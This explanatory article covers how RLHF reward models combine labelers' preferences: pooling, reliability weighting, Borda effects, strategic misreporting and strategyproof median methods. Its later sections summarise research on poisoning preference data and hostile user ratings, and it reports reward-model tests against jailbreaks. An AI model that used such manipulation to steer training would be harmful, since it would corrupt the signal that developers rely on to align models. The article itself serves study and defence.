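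### One labeler with many comparisons

Suppose 100 labelers each compare answers A and B once, and 60 choose A. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A is 60%, so the fitted difference r(A) − r(B) is ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. One of the 40 labelers who chose B then submits extra comparisons of A and B, choosing B every time.

| Extra comparisons | Choices of A and B | Difference, pooled | Predicted share preferring A | Difference, equal weight per labeler |
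|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | 0.41 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 20 | 60 and 60 | 0 | 50% | 0.41 |
| 50 | 60 and 90 | −0.41 | 40% | 0.41 |
| 200 | 60 and 240 | −1.39 | 20% | 0.41 |

With equal weight per labeler, each of the 51 comparisons in the third row counts as 1/51 of a vote, so this labeler still has one vote in 100. A real labeler would rarely see the same pair 50 times, but could favor the same kind of answer, such as a shorter one, across many requests. The reward model would then learn that preference from the pooled data and apply it to new answers.

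### Error or disagreement

The original 60 to 40 split could mean that all 100 labelers have the same slight preference, each choosing A 60% of the time, or that 60 of them always choose A and the other 40 always choose B. The fitted difference is 0.41 in both cases, although only the first matches the assumption behind the formula.

Asking the labelers the same question again would distinguish the two cases. In the first, labelers would repeat their own answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and in the second they would always repeat it. This test works only if the project records who gave each answer.

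*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes reliability scores based on consistency, including whether labelers give the same answer later or when the question is framed differently. The training loss then gives less weight to inconsistent labelers. Labelers with unusual but consistent preferences keep full weight, as do attackers who lie consistently.

Reliability models like Dawid-Skene compare labelers with one another, so they can misclassify disagreement as error. Suppose 60% of a project's labelers belong to one camp and 40% to another. The camps agree on 80% of the questions and always disagree on the rest. Five randomly chosen labelers answer each question. On the disputed questions, at least three of the five belong to the smaller camp 32% of the time, so the majority vote favors that camp's answer.

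With enough data, Dawid-Skene estimates the larger camp's accuracy at over 99% and the smaller camp's at about 82%, even though nobody in this example made a mistake. Two labelers from the larger camp then outvote three from the smaller one, so the smaller camp's answer wins on only 9% of the disputed questions. Pooling every comparison separately would at least keep the smaller camp's 40% of the labels on those questions, which would limit the difference in scores to 0.41.

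Whether a labeler's disagreement counts as error depends on what the developer hired the labelers to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the researchers who developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as saying that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. One of their criteria for rejecting candidates was agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time. A reliability model makes sense if labelers are hired to apply the researchers' standard, because there is then a correct answer. But if they are hired to represent the public, the same screening removes people for having different views.

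Even so, the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Two randomly chosen labelers would agree about that often if every comparison split the group 84% to 16%. The agreement rate alone can't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from real differences in preference.

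### A reliability model on real preference data

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied a version of Dawid-Skene to comparisons of chatbot answers. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, though they describe it as a statistical summary of people's views, not the one correct answer. Their method infers whether the first answer is better, the second is better or the two are tied, and leaves out the ties. It also gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable labelers disagree. A 60 to 40 split among equally reliable labelers gets about 58% of the weight of a unanimous choice.

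Llama-3-8B, a small language model, was trained on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 labelers. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on a set of difficult requests.

| How they prepared the comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, without the least confident comparisons | 45.2% |
| Less weight for disputed comparisons, no reliability estimates | 42.5% |
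| Reliability estimates only | 45.4% |
| Reliability estimates and less weight for disputed comparisons | 46.6% |

Estimating labelers' reliability accounts for most of the gain. But dropping the comparisons that labelers felt least sure about achieved half as much, and it doesn't require knowing who the labelers are.

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two language models, three training methods, two datasets and three measures. The full method improved 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them significantly, and lowered the other four. Half of the scores come from the HelpSteer2 dataset, which doesn't identify its labelers, so they used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the labeler. The gains on that dataset are therefore weak evidence for keeping real identities.

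The method also classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes. Leaving out the ties avoids training the language model on disputed preferences, but it discards many comparisons that would show where people differ. Overall win rates can't show whether this leaves a minority worse off. Huang and colleagues also did not test deliberately hostile labelers.

### What a pooled reward model computes

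Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when labelers want different things, a reward model fit with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count. Borda count is a voting rule, and here it means the average probability that a labeler prefers an answer to another one. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

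This can change the winner when the comparison includes a third answer. Suppose the 60 labelers who prefer A rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The pooled reward model scores B highest and predicts that 58% of labelers prefer it to A, but 60% actually prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can reject an option that would beat every other one head to head. The result may still be fair, since B is everyone's first or second choice. But the developer may not realise that B won only because C was included in the comparisons.

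A pooled reward model also does not reflect how much a choice matters to people. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit from seeing this information and the other 20% gain ten. Including it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the reward model scores a response with the information 1.39 lower than one without it.

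Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use comparisons like these to recover the ranking by average benefit. Labeler identities alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a student who always asks for grant information might care about it a little or a lot. With identities, however, the developer would see that the same students ask for it every time and could then find out why.

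Pooling does not cause this harm when the differences between labelers behave like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Under mild conditions on that noise, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit.

### Representing more than one preference

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides methods for handling differing preferences into those that use information about the labelers and those that learn a range of possible scores for each answer.

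Siththaranjan and colleagues took the latter approach, which doesn't require labeler identities. They used a dataset in which half the comparisons reflect which answer is more helpful and the other half which is less harmful. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with labelers on helpfulness |
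|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The range of scores helped only when each answer was judged by the low end of its range. A helpful but harmful answer has a wide range because the two kinds of comparison disagree about it. The missing information was which instruction the labelers had followed, which a developer could simply record. Judging by the low end could also let a small hostile group lower a good answer's score by consistently rejecting it.

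Labeler-aware methods can learn a separate reward for each person. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), the reward for labeler n is a weighted mix of K shared reward functions:

rₙ(A) = Σₖ wₙₖ vₖ(A)

Each labeler's weights wₙₖ are nonnegative and add up to 1. If one function rewards brevity and another thoroughness, a labeler who mostly wants short answers might have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This method uses a labeler's identity to model their preferences, not their reliability. Because labelers share the functions, each needs only K weights of their own.

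Even this may be possible without labeler identities. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) used an anonymous pool of feedback to learn the main ways in which preferences differ, and then adapted the learned behavior to new users. Their experiments involved control tasks, not chatbots.

A developer who releases one chatbot for everyone still has to combine these different rewards. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work in which researchers learned a reward for each group and then chose the behavior that was best for the worst-off group, which can protect a minority from being outvoted.

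### Labelers who misreport their preferences

People who care about the outcome may have a reason to lie. In the example with three answers, the 60 labelers who like A best end up with B. If 21 of them falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average drops from 70% to 59.5%, and A wins with 60%. These labelers are trying to move the model towards what they want, not to damage it.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze labelers who misreport their preferences. They assume that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the developer wants the highest average reward across labelers. In one of their proofs, which uses two labelers and two answers, the first labeler cares only about the first feature but pretends to dislike the second.

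| | Reward for labeler 1 | Reward for labeler 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, honest reports | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B, honest reports | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Answer A, labeler 1 lies | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Answer B, labeler 1 lies | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

The lie makes B look better on average, so labeler 1 gets a true reward of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and labeler 2 gets 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeler can reduce the average reward almost to zero, however many honest labelers there are. In their construction, every honest labeler mildly prefers one answer. The other answer is worthless to them and nearly worthless to the strategic labeler, but it has a feature that nobody cares about. The strategic labeler claims to care about that feature as strongly as the method allows. In the Bradley-Terry model, stronger preferences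 lead to more consistent choices, so a labeler can exaggerate a preference by always choosing the same way.

The attack in this example works because the honest preferences are weak. With 100 labelers, each honest labeler's preference has only 1/99 of the maximum strength, so one exaggerated preference can outweigh all the honest ones combined. Scaling everyone's preferences to the same strength would defeat this attack, but would also remove real differences in how much people care.

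The method that fails here already estimates a separate reward for each labeler, so keeping identities doesn't protect against exaggeration. Keeping them can even give an exaggerator more influence than pooling would. In the pool of 100 comparisons, one labeler who switches from A to B changes the split from 60–40 to 59–41 and the score difference from 0.41 to 0.36. Exaggerating the strength of that preference has no further effect, as long as each labeler submits only one comparison.

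A method that protects the worst-off labeler can be manipulated in a similar way. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a labeler can get their favorite answer by pretending that the alternative is worth nothing to them.

### What it costs to remove the incentive

A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward for k labelers, or 1% for 100 labelers.

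The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, by which a deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners is strategyproof only if one fixed voter always decides. Suppose there are 100 voters, and the deciding voter gets a reward of 1 from answer A and slightly less from B, while the other 99 each get 1 from B and nothing from A. The rule chooses A, for a total reward of 1, although B would have given almost 100. Choosing the deciding voter at random doesn't improve the worst case.

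They therefore propose a method that leaves a small incentive to lie. It also requires that the language model can adjust each feature of its answers independently, for example making them shorter without making them less polite. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's feature weights from that labeler's comparisons alone, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights.
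3. Choose the behavior with the highest reward under the least favorable medians that the margins of error allow.

Suppose five labelers give humor weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. The average is 0.26 and the median is 0.3, so either one gives humor a positive weight. If the last labeler claims a weight of −10 instead, the average falls to −1.72, but the median stays at 0.3.

With d features and n comparisons from each labeler, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks like √(d/n), provided that the comparisons cover the possible behaviors well. The guaranteed loss in average reward is of the order

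√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term comes from using a median instead of an average. The second comes from estimating each labeler's weights separately, and it grows with the number of labelers unless each supplies much more data. The two terms are equal when n = k³, which, ignoring constants, means 1,000 comparisons from each of 10 labelers or a million from each of 100.

Even when all labelers want the same thing, the upper bound on the loss is k times the bound for a single labeler. Part of this factor may come from the proof, which adds up the estimation errors of all the labelers even though, for any one feature, the median can't be off by more than the largest of those errors.

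The first term has a more serious problem. The proof that it shrinks as labelers join assumes that the median approaches the average, which is true when preferences are spread symmetrically. In the Pell Grant example, the average benefit is 1.2 and the median is −1, no matter how many students take part. Like the pooled reward model, the median therefore doesn't reflect the benefit to low-income students. Kleine Buening and colleagues test none of this in experiments, and their theory covers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

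### Hostile feedback

Companies also train chatbots on ratings from ordinary users. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that hostile ratings in simulated user feedback could change what small language models state as fact, although people commonly assume that pooling many users' ratings dilutes the effect of a malicious one. Earlier studies summarised in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) found that small shares of poisoned preference data can noticeably shift a model's behavior.

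These findings show that hostile feedback is a problem for preference training, but they do not show how much labeler identities would help. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) comes closer to testing that, in simulated control tasks. Its method needs only an identifier for each labeler and can reverse the choices of those who consistently prefer the wrong behavior. The method learned the tasks well in settings where giving all labelers equal weight failed.

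Reversing a labeler's choices is reasonable if everyone is judging the same task and some are lying. But with chatbots, the method may reverse the choices of one of the 40 people who honestly prefer B.

No known study directly compares pooled and labeler-aware reward models for language models under the same attack, though one may exist. A useful test would include a pooled model with a cap on the number of comparisons from each labeler, which Dawson and Polikar's flooding experiment lacked. It would also need honest labelers with unusual preferences, because a method could resist the attack by ignoring these labelers along with the attackers.
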